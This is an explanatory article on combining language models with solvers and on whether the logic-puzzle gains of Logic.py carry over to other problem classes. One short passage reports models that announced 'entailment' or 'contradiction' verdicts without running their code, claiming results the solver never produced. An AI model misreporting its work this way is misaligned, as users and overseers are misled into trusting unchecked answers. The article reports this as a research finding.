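# Do the gains from pairing language models with solvers carry over from logic puzzles to first-order logic, mathematics and optimisation?

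## How a language model works with a solver, and what transfer means

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing, which is also how it answers questions. It handles ordinary language well but is bad at long, exact reasoning, such as working out a timetable in which every choice rules out others. A solver searches for an answer by fixed, reliable rules, but it can only work on a problem stated in a formal language, not in English. Researchers have therefore combined the two, so that the language model translates the problem into a formal language, a step known as formalisation, and the solver looks for the answer. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2023 systems Logic-LM and LINC among the earlier attempts.

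Pairing language models with solvers has produced very large gains on logic-grid puzzles, as in *Logic.py* (2025). Whether such gains carry over to first-order logic, mathematics and optimisation depends on how much of the model's work the solver takes over in each field. It also depends on what "carry over" means, since people use the phrase in at least three ways.

### The division of labour

In 1997 the computer scientist Eugene Freuder summarised the promise of constraint programming as "The user states the problem, the computer solves it". Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, a tutorial on solvers and language models, says the hard part is stating the problem. Almost no one can write the constraints that define a "fair" timetable, even though everyone can describe one in words. The language model is used to turn that description into constraints.

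In one of Szeider's examples, a user asks a language model for the shortest tour of Austria's nine province capitals, starting in Vienna, and supplies a table of distances. The model writes a short program in MiniZinc, a language for stating constraint and optimisation problems. The program declares a list of nine positions, requires a different city in each, fixes Vienna as the first and sets total distance as the quantity to minimise. A solver then searches the 40,320 possible orders, so the model doesn't have to compare routes. The solver returns one order as a row of numbers, with a total of 1,564 km and a flag marking it as a proven optimum, and the model turns the numbers back into city names.

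The first program is often faulty, so most systems include a loop for correcting it. Szeider's system checks each constraint as the model adds it and sends back the line and column of any error. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) return the solver's output to the model, which chooses UPDATE to rewrite the program or PASS to accept the result. This repeats until the model chooses PASS or reaches the revision limit.

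Yang and colleagues distinguish solver-aided methods from program-aided ones. In a program-aided method, the model writes a program, for example in Python, and an interpreter carries out its steps. For the Austrian tour, the model using this method would have to design the search through the 40,320 orders itself, and a bug in that search would make the answer wrong even if the model had understood the question correctly. A solver needs only a description of what counts as a solution. Tool-integrated reasoning, in which a model alternates between writing text and running code, reading the results as it goes, can involve either approach.

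In practice, language models often do part of the solver's job themselves. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts at scheduling, planning and logic-grid problems by three reasoning models, which write out a long working before they answer. In 85% of the workings, the model tried out values and eliminated them. Mostly this was wasted effort, because the program then searched from scratch. But 47 programs printed an answer the model had already reached, without searching. Amonkar and colleagues also replaced the names, times and distances in two sets of scheduling problems with placeholders, and gave the program the real values only when it ran. The solver-like text fell by 97% and accuracy did not drop. On those problems, at least, a model can state a problem without solving it first.

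A model can also report a result that the solver never produced. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes models that gave verdicts such as "entailment" or "contradiction" without running their code. When the solver did run, it returned "neutral".

### What goes into a solver and what comes out

The simplest kind of solver is the SAT solver, named after the satisfiability problem. It takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values for the variables that make the formula true or reports that none exist. The problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every formula would yield fast methods for a huge range of other search problems. Nobody has found such a method, but solvers perform far better in practice than this suggests. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes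 a breakthrough around the turn of the millennium that sped up practical solving by orders of magnitude, and Szeider says that modern SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also accepts formulas about numbers, lists and other data types. Z3 is the best known, and cvc5 is another. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, a SAT engine combined with a specialised procedure for each data type. Suppose the SAT engine tries making *x* < *y*, *y* < *z* and *z* < *x* all true. The arithmetic procedure finds that no numbers fit and rules out the combination, and the engine tries another. The solver returns a value for every variable, "unsatisfiable", or sometimes "unknown".

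First-order logic can express statements with "every" and "some", such as "every student has a tutor". A first-order theorem prover takes premises and a conclusion and looks for a proof. Prover9, which researchers often pair with language models, uses resolution, according to *A Closer Look at Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (2024). Resolution combines two statements and removes the part on which they contradict each other. For example, "it is raining or the road is dry" and "it is not raining or the match is off" together give "the road is dry or the match is off". The prover adds the denial of the conclusion to the premises and repeats this step until it reaches a contradiction, which proves the conclusion, or until it runs out of statements to combine or time. SMT solvers can do much of the same work and also have built-in theories for things like arrays.

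Prolog and Pyke derive conclusions from if-then rules. Answer set programming (ASP), which Ishay and Lee use, allows rules with exceptions, such as "a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is a penguin". Its solver returns whole sets of conclusions that are consistent with the rules.

For optimisation, the formal language is usually an algebraic modelling language, which is used to state variables, constraints and an objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise). AMPL is a long-established example, and MiniZinc does the same job for constraint problems. The language passes the problem to a separate optimisation solver, such as the one in Google's OR-Tools, which returns the best assignment it has found and, if it finishes, a guarantee that no other is better.

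A proof assistant such as Lean requires much more. It takes a statement together with a proof, and either accepts the proof or returns an error message pointing to a step that fails. Lean can fill in small gaps, but a person or a model has to find the proof. Szeider reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 found a lower bound for a problem about Latin squares (grids in which no symbol repeats in a row or column) after 21 sessions of dead ends. Lean then checked about 340 lines of proof. In that case the model did much of the searching and Lean did the checking, so a success with Z3 on puzzles is weak evidence about Lean.

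### One puzzle read three ways

A toy problem from Amonkar and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, numbered from the left. Ann is somewhere to the left of Bob, and Cy is not in chair 1. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for their chairs, the formalisation is:

*a*, *b*, *c* ∈ {1, 2, 3}, all different
*a* < *b*
*c* ≠ 1

The puzzle is a constraint satisfaction problem. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, give the textbook definition of such a problem as a set of variables, a set of possible values for each, and constraints on which combinations are allowed. A solution gives every variable a value and breaks no constraint. For example, three people can fill three chairs in six ways. Putting Ann to the left of Bob leaves three of these, and keeping Cy out of chair 1 leaves two, (Ann, Bob, Cy) and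 (Ann, Cy, Bob). An SMT solver returns one of them. To get the other, one adds a constraint that excludes the first and runs the solver again. Once both are excluded, the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

A solver can test whether the clues entail that Ann is in chair 1. Premises entail a conclusion when no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, so the solver adds the denial of the conclusion to the premises and looks for a solution, as Feng and colleagues explain. Here the denial is *a* ≠ 1. Ann cannot be in chair 3, because Bob would have nowhere to sit, so she would be in 2 and Bob in 3. That would put Cy in chair 1, which the last clue forbids. No seating is left, so the clues entail that Ann is in chair 1. They do not entail that Cy is in chair 3, since Ann, Cy, Bob is a counterexample. They do not entail the denial of that statement either, so a benchmark would label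 it "neutral" or "unknown".

The puzzle becomes an optimisation problem if we ask for the lowest-numbered chair that Cy can have, which is 2. An optimisation solver finds this minimum directly. A satisfiability solver can find it in stages, by finding a seating with *c* ≤ 2 and then establishing that none exists with *c* ≤ 1.

All three questions used the same three lines of formalisation, with at most one more line added at the end. This is the best simple reason to expect the gain to carry over. The model has to read the clues correctly, and that task hardly changes from one question to the next. A solver always does the search, which is the part models fail at on large instances.

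The puzzle is an easy case, though, because all six arrangements can be listed. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some mechanical procedure always stops with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some procedure always stops with "yes" when the answer is yes, but may run for ever when the answer is no. It is undecidable if no procedure stops with the right answer in every case.

The seating puzzle is decidable, as is any problem with finitely many variables and finitely many values for each, although solving it may take impractically long. Entailment in full first-order logic is only semi-decidable. A good prover will eventually find a proof if there is one, but if it has found nothing after a minute, the conclusion may not follow or the prover may need more time. Statements about all whole numbers are harder still, as would be a claim about the seating for any number of chairs.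 Feng and colleagues define multiplication by repeated addition and ask cvc5 to prove that *x* × *y* = *y* × *x*, which it fails to do. The helper statement *x* × (*y* + 1) = *x* × *y* + *x* would advance the proof, but cvc5 cannot prove that directly either. Someone has to think of further steps, which is again work the solver does not do.

### Silent translation errors

A solver that never fails can still give a wrong answer if the formalisation is wrong. A silent translation error occurs when the formalisation runs and returns an answer but states a different problem from the one asked. For example, the model might leave out the clue about Cy.

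| Question | Correct answer | Answer without the clue about Cy |
|---|---|---|
| Find a seating | Ann, Bob, Cy or Ann, Cy, Bob | One of those two, or Cy, Ann, Bob |
| Must Ann be in chair 1? | Yes | No |
| What is the lowest chair for Cy? | 2 | 1 |

The effect of the same slip depends on the question. A solver asked for any seating may still return a legal one by luck, but a solver asked to minimise Cy's chair number is certain to return the illegal seating, because only the missing clue ruled it out. The solver gives no error message in any of the three cases, so a revision loop that relies on error messages has nothing to act on.

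Such errors are common in larger problems. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three models write programs for 100 combinatorial problems. They then examined by hand 750 wrong answers from the twelve problems that produced the largest number of impossible answers when the models used the OR-Tools solver from Python. All 750 arose in the translation. In 38% of them, the model had dropped one or two constraints from a long description. The solver then reports "OPTIMAL", which is correct for the problem it received. Another 36% involved answer-format conventions that the problem text had not specified, so the benchmark is arguably at fault for those.

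The typical mistakes in logic are different. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists "every" swapped with "some", reversed implications, and arguments in the wrong order, so that "Ann loves Bob" becomes "Bob loves Ann". Proof assistants are vulnerable too, because they accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested whether language models could find mismatches between formal statements and their informal originals in 92 problems from Lean benchmarks. The models caught most of the mismatches but raised so many false alarms that a person still had to check the results.

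### Solver gain

Solver gain is a model's accuracy with a solver minus its accuracy without one, on the same problems. A model that already scores 90% alone can gain at most 10 percentage points, however good the solver is.

Comparing the gains that models get from a solver requires knowing how well each model did alone. In Ishay and Lee's results on 100 of the hardest puzzles in ZebraLogic, a collection of logic-grid puzzles, the same system raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 38.0% to 84.3% and o4-mini from 88.7% to 95.0%. The gain in percentage points was about seven times as large for Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.3 against 6.3), but o4-mini had far fewer errors to remove. As a share of the errors each model made alone, the difference was much smaller, with the solver removing about 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56% for o4-mini.

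A solver can also help one model and hurt another on the same problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, He and Wang found that GPT-4o scored 94.6% when it reasoned in prose and 87.7% when it wrote Python for a symbolic algebra library. CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, rose from 22.1% in prose to 38.9% with Python. The comparison is imperfect because CodeLlama-13B's prompt for the Python run included a worked example and GPT-4o's did not. Still, translating problems into formal code introduces some errors, and a model that rarely makes mistakes on the problems has few other errors for the solver to prevent.

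Even for one model, the measured gain from a solver can depend on the prompt chosen for the baseline. Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, tested GPT-4o on FOLIO, a set of first-order logic questions in natural English. It scored 69.1% with a solver and 63.7% when asked directly, a gain of 5.4 points. But when the direct prompt also named the type of reasoning required, GPT-4o scored 76.0% without a solver, 6.9 points higher than with one.

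Measuring the gain from a solver requires scores for the same model with and without it. He and Wang report that CodeLlama-13B with a solver solved 20.0% of the hard ZebraLogic puzzles, against 8.9% for GPT-4o without one. That is a striking result for a small model, but they give no score for CodeLlama-13B alone on those puzzles, so the comparison doesn't show how much the solver helped.

### Three kinds of transfer

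Transfer of the method means that the same recipe, rebuilt with new prompts or a new formal language, also gives a gain on another problem class. A problem class is a family of problems with the same formal shape, such as constraint satisfaction or linear programming. A prompt of under 50 lines sets up Szeider's coding agent for constraint problems, and a different prompt sets it up for ASP. This easy rebuilding makes transfer of the method easy to test, but showing a gain on the new class still requires comparing scores with and without the solver.

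Transfer of one system is a stricter standard. A single system must give gains on several problem classes without anyone changing the formal language or the prompt between them. Xu and colleagues built a system that sorts incoming problems and sends each to Pyke, Prover9, Z3 or MiniZinc. With GPT-4o it chose the expected solver 98% of the time. It scored 94.7% on ProofWriter, a set of rule-based deduction questions, against 60.3% for GPT-4o with a direct prompt that named the type of reasoning, but on FOLIO it scored 6.9 points below the same baseline. Ishay and Lee used one formal language and one set of instructions across six benchmarks, and average accuracy over five models rose from 51.3% to 78.0%. Yet o4-mini, which gained on the logic grids, fell from 81.0% to 72.7% on a set of disguised planning problems. So a system can have a good average over several classes and still lose accuracy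 on one of them, and a recipe that works on each class after hand-tuning may still fail as a single system.

A trained skill transfers when training a model to use tools on one class of problems also improves it on classes it was not trained on. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to work with solvers over several turns. They report improvements on logic tasks both inside and outside the training domain. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports wider transfer. After training only on mathematics problems with code, its model, Qwen2.5-7B, also improved in physics, business, philosophy and biology. However, the tool was code execution, so the result is more relevant to whether tool use transfers than to whether formalisation does.

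An unchanged system can do well on several classes without such learning. If the model's original training data included both Z3 and MiniZinc, it may write each competently without either having helped with the other. A trained skill can also transfer to a class where the solver gain is negative, because transfer compares scores with tools before and after training, while solver gain compares scores with and without tools. Suppose a model scores 40% with tools on a new class before training and 60% afterwards, but the trained model scores 70% without tools. The skill has transferred, since the score with tools rose by 20 points, but the trained model still scores 10 points lower with tools than without them.

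Xu and colleagues' smaller models come close to this in practice. On a mixture of all their problem types, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B scored 56.0% alone and 26.2% inside the solver system. It picked the right solver 93% of the time, but most of the small models' errors were invalid formalisations. Training on formalisations written by GPT-4o raised the system's score to 59.6%, slightly above the untrained model's score without a solver. The improvement was very uneven, with accuracy rising from 6.1% to 89.4% on PrOntoQA, another set of simple deduction questions, but only from 2.8% to 3.1% on FOLIO.

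## The logic-grid result that raised the question

In February 2025, Pascal Kesseli, Peter O'Hearn and Ricardo Silveira Cabral of Meta published *Logic.py*. They paired an ordinary open model, Llama 3.1 70B, with a solver, and the combination beat every model on the public leaderboard for logic-grid puzzles. They tested only these puzzles, and wrote that further experiments were needed to show whether the approach extends to other tools and kinds of problem.

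### The puzzles

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, a set of 1,000 puzzles also known as ZebraLogicBench. Each puzzle has a row of numbered houses and a list of attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Every value of an attribute belongs to exactly one house, and the clues determine which. In one three-house example, the clues include "The person who loves cooking is directly left of the person who likes milk" and "The person who likes milk is not in the second house". The person who likes milk must therefore be in house 3, and the person who loves cooking in house 2.

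The puzzles have two to six houses and two to six attributes, with 40 puzzles for each of the 25 sizes. The values of one attribute can be arranged across *N* houses in *N*! ways, so a puzzle with *M* attributes has (*N*!)^*M* possible grids. A puzzle with three houses and three attributes has 216 possible grids, and one with six of each has about 1.4 × 10^17.

To make a puzzle, a program fills in a grid at random and uses fixed sentence templates to list the clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, checking with a SAT solver that the original grid is still the only solution, until it can remove no more.

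This design makes the puzzles close to a best case for a solver. The clues follow about ten patterns and need no outside knowledge, so a model has little to misread. But the search grows enormously with the size of the grid. Llama 3.1 70B alone solved 67.8% of the puzzles with fewer than 1,000 possible grids and none of those with ten billion or more.

### From clue to solver

The *Logic.py* system asks the model for two pieces of code in a small language, also called Logic.py, which looks like Python. The first is a data structure that describes what an answer looks like. The second is a validation function, which takes a proposed answer and asserts that each clue holds. In simplified form, the clue about cooking and milk could look like this:

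```
class House:
    number: Unique[Domain[int, range(1, 4)]]
    hobby: Unique[Domain[str, "photography", "cooking", "gardening"]]
    drink: Unique[Domain[str, "milk", "water", "tea"]]

class Solution:
    houses: list[House, 3]

def validate(solution):
    for a in solution.houses:
        for b in solution.houses:
            if a.hobby == "cooking" and b.drink == "milk":
                assert a.number + 1 == b.number
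```

"Domain" lists the allowed values (in Python, range(1, 4) means 1, 2 and 3), and "Unique" means no two houses have the same value. The function only checks a finished grid.

The system converts this code to C and passes it to CBMC, a model checker. Engineers normally use model checkers to find bugs, meaning inputs that make a program break a stated condition. CBMC does this by turning the program into a large logical formula and searching for values that satisfy it. To solve a puzzle this way, one leaves the grid unspecified, restricts the search to grids that satisfy every clue, and adds a condition that always fails. The bug that CBMC reports is then a grid that satisfies every clue, which is the solution.

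Earlier work had models write directly for the solver. Berman, Ray and McKeown (2024), in *Solving Zebra Puzzles Using Constraint-Guided Multi-Agent Systems*, split each puzzle into smaller parts and had several language-model agents write it in SMT-LIB, the standard text format for SMT solvers. A theorem prover ran the result, and the agents used its feedback to revise their code. SMT-LIB has no built-in concept of a house with attributes, so the model has to declare every variable and spell out every "all different" condition. Kesseli and colleagues wanted a language suited to what the model has to express. In their language, the word "Unique" replaces a whole group of conditions, and the rest is close to Python, which is far more common than SMT-LIB in models' training data.

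It is unclear how much the small language contributed, because the study has no run in which the same Llama model writes raw SMT. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) offer a partial comparison in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*. They adapted Logic-LM, the 2023 system, so that the model wrote each clue as a bare arithmetic constraint on house numbers. With Devstral Small 2, this version solved 82.2% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, compared with 91.3% for Logic.py. But only Logic.py could retry after an error, which may account for some of the nine-point difference.

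### The scores

| System | All puzzles | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 24.9% | 73.6% | 6.0% |
| o1-preview alone | 71.4% | 98.6% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with Logic.py | 91.4% | 97.9% | 88.9% |

Adding a solver raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by 66.5 percentage points overall, with gains of about 24 points on the easy puzzles and about 83 on the hard ones. On the easy puzzles, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did slightly better with no solver. The larger gain on the hard puzzles is what one would expect if Llama could already read the clues but failed at the search.

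Kesseli and colleagues ran only their own system and took all the other scores from the leaderboard. The model alone therefore had one attempt at each puzzle, while the system could retry after a failed attempt. But extra attempts are unlikely to explain much of the gain. When Lin and colleagues sampled 32 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o and took a majority vote, accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 38.0%. The solver adds a way to recognise some of the bad attempts.

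The result also holds up outside Meta. Skaisgiris and colleagues reran Logic.py with newer open models of 20 to 30 billion parameters, less than half the size of Llama 3.1 70B, and most of their scores fell between 86% and 94%. However, they added instructions to the prompt about how to lay out the houses. By then, o3-mini at its high setting had reached 91.7% on the leaderboard without a solver, so Logic.py no longer has the lead that made its result striking in early 2025.

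### What the system left out

If the code had a syntax error, or if the solver found that no grid could satisfy the constraints, the first version of the system discarded the attempt and started again without showing the model what had gone wrong. Kesseli and colleagues suggested that a later version might show the model its errors, but they were unsure whether repairing an attempt would work better than restarting. Skaisgiris and colleagues describe Logic.py as returning errors to the model, so the code may have changed since then.

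The other gap matters more for silent translation errors. A formalisation that is too strict usually contradicts itself, and the solver reports this. One that is too loose allows extra grids, and the solver returns whichever it finds first. Kesseli and colleagues point out that a solver can detect this problem by looking for a second solution, but they did not build this check or tell the model that every puzzle has exactly one solution.

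Checking for a second solution would be unusually effective on ZebraLogic. The puzzle generator keeps a clue only if removing it would allow another solution, so if the model drops one clue and gets the rest right, a second solution must exist. Most practical problems offer no such guarantee. A school can have thousands of acceptable timetables, so finding two does not show that the model left out a constraint.

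### The authors' doubts and plans

Kesseli and colleagues list two threats to the validity of their result. The first is that they had tried only logic-grid puzzles, and the method might help less on other search problems. They suggest this could be because Logic.py was an incomplete prototype that lacked some common features of Python, which more programming could fix, or because other problems are harder for language models to formalise, which would limit the whole approach.

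The second threat is that the result may not carry over to other tools. A small language had worked well as a way for a model to operate a constraint solver, but this did not show that the approach would work for numerical computing languages or algebraic modelling languages. The researchers planned to try both to improve models' mathematics. They also named optimisation as a possible application, and said they were already building a language for first-order logic, to be tested on FOLIO. In the longer term, they suggested training neural networks to search the way solvers do, so that models would also improve on problems that no one had translated for a solver.

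Little of this has appeared in public. A revised version of the paper came out at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The original abstract named only the ZebraLogicBench puzzles. The revised abstract says the method works on "benchmarks like" ZebraLogicBench, but still gives scores only for those puzzles. Meta's public code repository, *Polymath*, listed support for FOLIO as work in progress in March 2025. By May, Meta had added a command for running the system on FOLIO, but no scores. Support for τ-bench, a test of how well AI agents use tools in customer-service conversations, was still unfinished.

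The three authors do not seem to have published a later paper that applies the method to optimisation or mathematics. Kesseli's work moved towards training models to write code. *Pascal Kesseli*, a profile on the conference website Researchr, lists contributions to Meta's Code World Model, work on reinforcement learning, and a recent move to Microsoft. The evidence on other problem classes therefore comes almost entirely from other teams, who used different languages, solvers and models.

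### A more specialised method for the same puzzles

Skaisgiris and colleagues raised the score on ZebraLogic to 97.9% in 2026 with a method that gives the model much less to write. The method provides ten prewritten functions, one for each kind of clue, and the model only has to choose a function and fill in the values. For the clue about cooking and milk, it would call the function for "directly left of" with "hobby_cooking" and "drink_milk". Before calling any functions, the model rewrites the whole puzzle so that every value includes the name of its attribute, which helps distinguish a cat listed as a pet from a cat listed under another attribute.

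The functions use a different kind of solver, one for the exact cover problem. Given a set of items and a list of options that each cover some of them, the task is to choose options so that every item is covered exactly once. Here the items are the clues and the spaces in the grid, such as "the drink in house 2". With three houses, the clue about cooking and milk has two options: cooking in house 1 with milk in house 2, or cooking in house 2 with milk in house 3. The solver must choose exactly one of them, and it may not combine options that put the same value in different houses. The rule that each value belongs to one house is therefore built into the problem's form, so the model never has to write it.

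The system also includes the check that Logic.py lacked. It first compares the number of function calls with the number of clues, and runs the solver if they match. If the solver finds no solution or more than one, the system prompts the model to revise at least one call. Devstral Small 2, the best-scoring model, scored 97.9% with or without this loop. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the loop raised the score from 69.4% to 84.7%.

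The advantage over Logic.py depends on the model. These are the scores on ZebraLogic for one family, Qwen3, at six sizes measured in billions of parameters:

| Model size | Alone | With Logic.py | With exact cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| 1.7 | 44.6% | 0.8% | 28.1% |
| 4 | 52.7% | 68.0% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 51.8% | 74.3% | 88.3% |
| 14 | 56.9% | 83.5% | 94.4% |
| 30 | 54.2% | 93.3% | 95.6% |

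The two smallest models lose accuracy with either solver because they cannot produce usable input for it. At 4 billion parameters, accuracy is 17 points higher with the ready-made functions than with Logic.py, but at 30 billion the difference is only about two points. Skaisgiris and colleagues limited each answer to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), which probably lowered the larger models' scores without a solver. The limit may also explain why Logic.py did better with some models that write long workings, such as gpt-oss-20b, which solved 93.5% of the puzzles with Logic.py and 84.7% with exact cover.

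The order reversed on larger puzzles. Skaisgiris and colleagues made a set of 400, called ZebraExtreme, with seven or eight houses and up to ten attributes, and raised the token limit to 30,720. On this set, gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of the puzzles with exact cover and 36.5% with Logic.py.

The few remaining errors on ZebraLogic came from translation and formatting, not search. Of the 21 puzzles that Devstral Small 2 got wrong, the model mistranslated 18, and in the other three the program made an error converting a correct solution back into the required format. One of the 18 was a two-house puzzle with "cat" in two lists, one of pets and one of animals that people keep. The model chose the wrong list for a clue about "the person who has a cat", which made the constraints contradictory.

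The exact-cover system scores higher but is the more specialised of the two. None of its ten functions can express "either Eric drinks milk or Arnold gardens", a constraint that takes one line in a language like Python. Its feedback also assumes a single solution, so the system would reject a correct formalisation of most timetabling problems. Exact cover can represent many combinatorial problems, but a person would have to write a new set of functions for each. Skaisgiris and colleagues leave automatic generation of these encodings to future work.

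## Four views on whether the gain carries over

Researchers explain gains like the one Llama 3.1 70B made on logic grids in four ways, and each implies a different result on other problems. The gain could come from dividing the work between model and solver, which might help almost anywhere. It could come from the puzzles, which suit a solver unusually well, or from the ability to run code of any kind. Or it could reflect a weakness at searching that newer models are losing.

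### Formalise-and-solve is a general method

Describing a problem usually takes far less work than solving it. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) give the usual estimate in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. For *n* variables with *d* possible values each, the work of formalising grows like *n* + *d*, while the number of combinations to search grows, at worst, like *d*^*n*. Five variables with five values each give 10 items to write down and 3,125 combinations to search. Ten variables with ten values each give 20 items and ten billion combinations. The estimate leaves out the constraints, which the model also has to write, but each takes only a line or two however large the search is. Good solvers examine only a small part of the combinations, so the real gap is smaller, but the argument holds as long as the work of searching grows faster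 than the work of describing.

Many problems can also be converted into a few solver formats. Because SAT is NP-complete, any problem in the class NP (roughly, those whose proposed solutions are quick to check) can be converted efficiently into a SAT formula. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) lists software verification, circuit checking and package dependencies among the practical examples. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) claims that a "substantial subset" of the constraint-heavy tasks people already give to language models fit naturally into satisfiability or optimisation. Some of these tasks don't look like satisfiability problems at first. For example, Sun and Meel ask how many ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets into boxes of four and six. A solver can list every pair of whole numbers with 4*a* + 6*b* = 50, which gives four ways.

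A reduction, however, starts from a problem already stated formally, and the language model has to produce that formal statement. In *Logic.py*, Kesseli and colleagues compare the situation to compilers, where theory guarantees that a translation into machine code exists but not that it will be efficient. Similarly, it seemed likely that solvers could help with logic problems in English, but it was not obvious in advance how much they would help.

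Two systems from 2023 were among the first to try the method on several problem classes. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, gave each class its own formal language and solver. The model received a description of the language's grammar and a few worked examples. If the formalisation did not run, the system fell back on chain of thought, in which the model reasons in prose before answering. These are the scores with GPT-4:

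| Dataset | Problems | Solver | Chain of thought | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Simple deduction | Pyke | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | Rule-based deduction | Pyke | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| FOLIO | First-order logic | Prover9 | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | Ordering objects | python-constraint | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| AR-LSAT | Law-school admission puzzles | Z3 | 35.1% | 43.0% |

Four of the five classes gained 8 to 12 percentage points. The headline 18.4% improvement over chain of thought is a relative figure for the older GPT-3.5, whose average gain was about nine percentage points. On AR-LSAT, only 32.6% of GPT-4's formalisations ran, so chain of thought supplied most of the answers credited to Logic-LM.

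Pan and colleagues' best evidence that their method is general comes from varying the difficulty within one dataset. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead over chain of thought was 7.1% on questions that needed no inference and 39.4% on the set that needed up to five steps. They argue that the difficulty of writing a problem in logic "should remain relatively constant" as the reasoning gets deeper.

In *SatLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) used one solver, Z3, for everything. They divide solving a problem into parsing it, planning a solution and executing the plan. In chain of thought, the model does all three. In a program-aided method, the model parses and plans, and an interpreter executes the plan. In SatLM, the model only parses, which they call "an easier problem for LLMs than planning". Most of their results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on code, are below. Two datasets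 have no score for Python programs because they judged the program-aided method inapplicable to those datasets.

| Dataset | Problems | Chain of thought | Python program | SatLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 62.7% | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| GSM-SYS | Arithmetic needing systems of equations | 46.5% | 43.4% | 69.4% |
| ALGEBRA | Textbook algebra | 53.6% | 52.3% | 77.5% |
| AR-LSAT | Law-school admission puzzles | 23.5% | – | 35.0% |
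| BoardgameQA | Rules that can conflict | 60.7% | – | 79.4% |
| CLUTRR | Family relationships | 40.8% | 58.9% | 68.3% |
| ProofWriter | Rule-based deduction | 80.1% | 83.7% | 99.7% |

In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues separated the effect of the formal statement from that of the solver by having the model write the formulas and then solve them itself in prose. The model scored 54.5% on GSM-SYS, eight points above ordinary chain of thought, and passing the formulas to Z3 added another 15 points. So part of the gain credited to the solver comes from having the model state the problem before trying to solve it.

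SatLM is closer to being a single system than the other, but it still needed different worked examples for each dataset. Both results show that the method transfers.

### The gain belongs to certain classes

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps only when a problem "requires limited implicit reasoning but involves an ample search space". They use "implicit reasoning" to mean working out rules that the text doesn't state, such as what everyday words imply about quantities. Logic grids require almost no implicit reasoning but a lot of search.

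A simplified formula shows why both conditions matter. Let *s* be the share of problems that the model solves alone and *f* the share that it formalises correctly. If the solver always finishes, and an incorrect formalisation always gives a wrong answer, then

solver gain = *f* − *s*

Explicit rules keep *f* high, and a large search keeps *s* low. The gain disappears if either condition fails. On PrOntoQA, for example, Logic-LM scored 83.2% with GPT-4's formalisations, all of which ran, while GPT-4 reasoning in prose scored 98.8%. Pan and colleagues suggest that prose reasoning naturally moves forward from known facts to new ones, which is how PrOntoQA's questions work. They expect solvers to help more with constraint puzzles, which require trying out assumptions and eliminating cases.

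*Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) turns this view into a prediction that a solver system will do at least as well as self-consistency, with less generated text, on tasks with "explicit constraints, limited ambiguity, and non-trivial search spaces". In self-consistency, a model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. The study explicitly claims no general improvement in reasoning, and it raises the question of which classes of task a model should answer directly.

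SatLM beat chain of thought by almost 19 points on BoardgameQA, which counts against the view because those problems require background knowledge, such as that red is a primary colour. Ye and colleagues found that the model often supplied the missing facts while writing the formulas. In a word problem about chickens and cows, for instance, it wrote formulas in which "animals" covered both. Unstated information therefore doesn't always prevent a gain, although Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which implicit constraints made problems systematically harder.

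The boundary also depends on the model. School arithmetic suited a solver when the model was CodeLlama-13B but not when it was GPT-4o. Researchers can count the possible grids in a puzzle before running an experiment, but they have no comparable measure of how much a text leaves unsaid. This makes it easy to conclude after a failure that the problem was too implicit.

### What carries over is running code

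The dedicated solver may matter less than the ability to run programs. A Python interpreter can do arithmetic, search through cases and test a guess, and models' training data contains far more Python than solver code. In the 2025 comparison by Amonkar and colleagues, Python beat code for an SMT solver in 15 of 24 pairings of model and dataset, even though these were constraint problems.

The evidence from 2023, however, favours solvers. SatLM beat Python programs by 26 points on GSM-SYS, and Pan and colleagues thought programs were a poor fit for logic because hypotheses and elimination are hard to write as a sequence of commands. Newer models are better at writing search programs, which may explain why later results differ.

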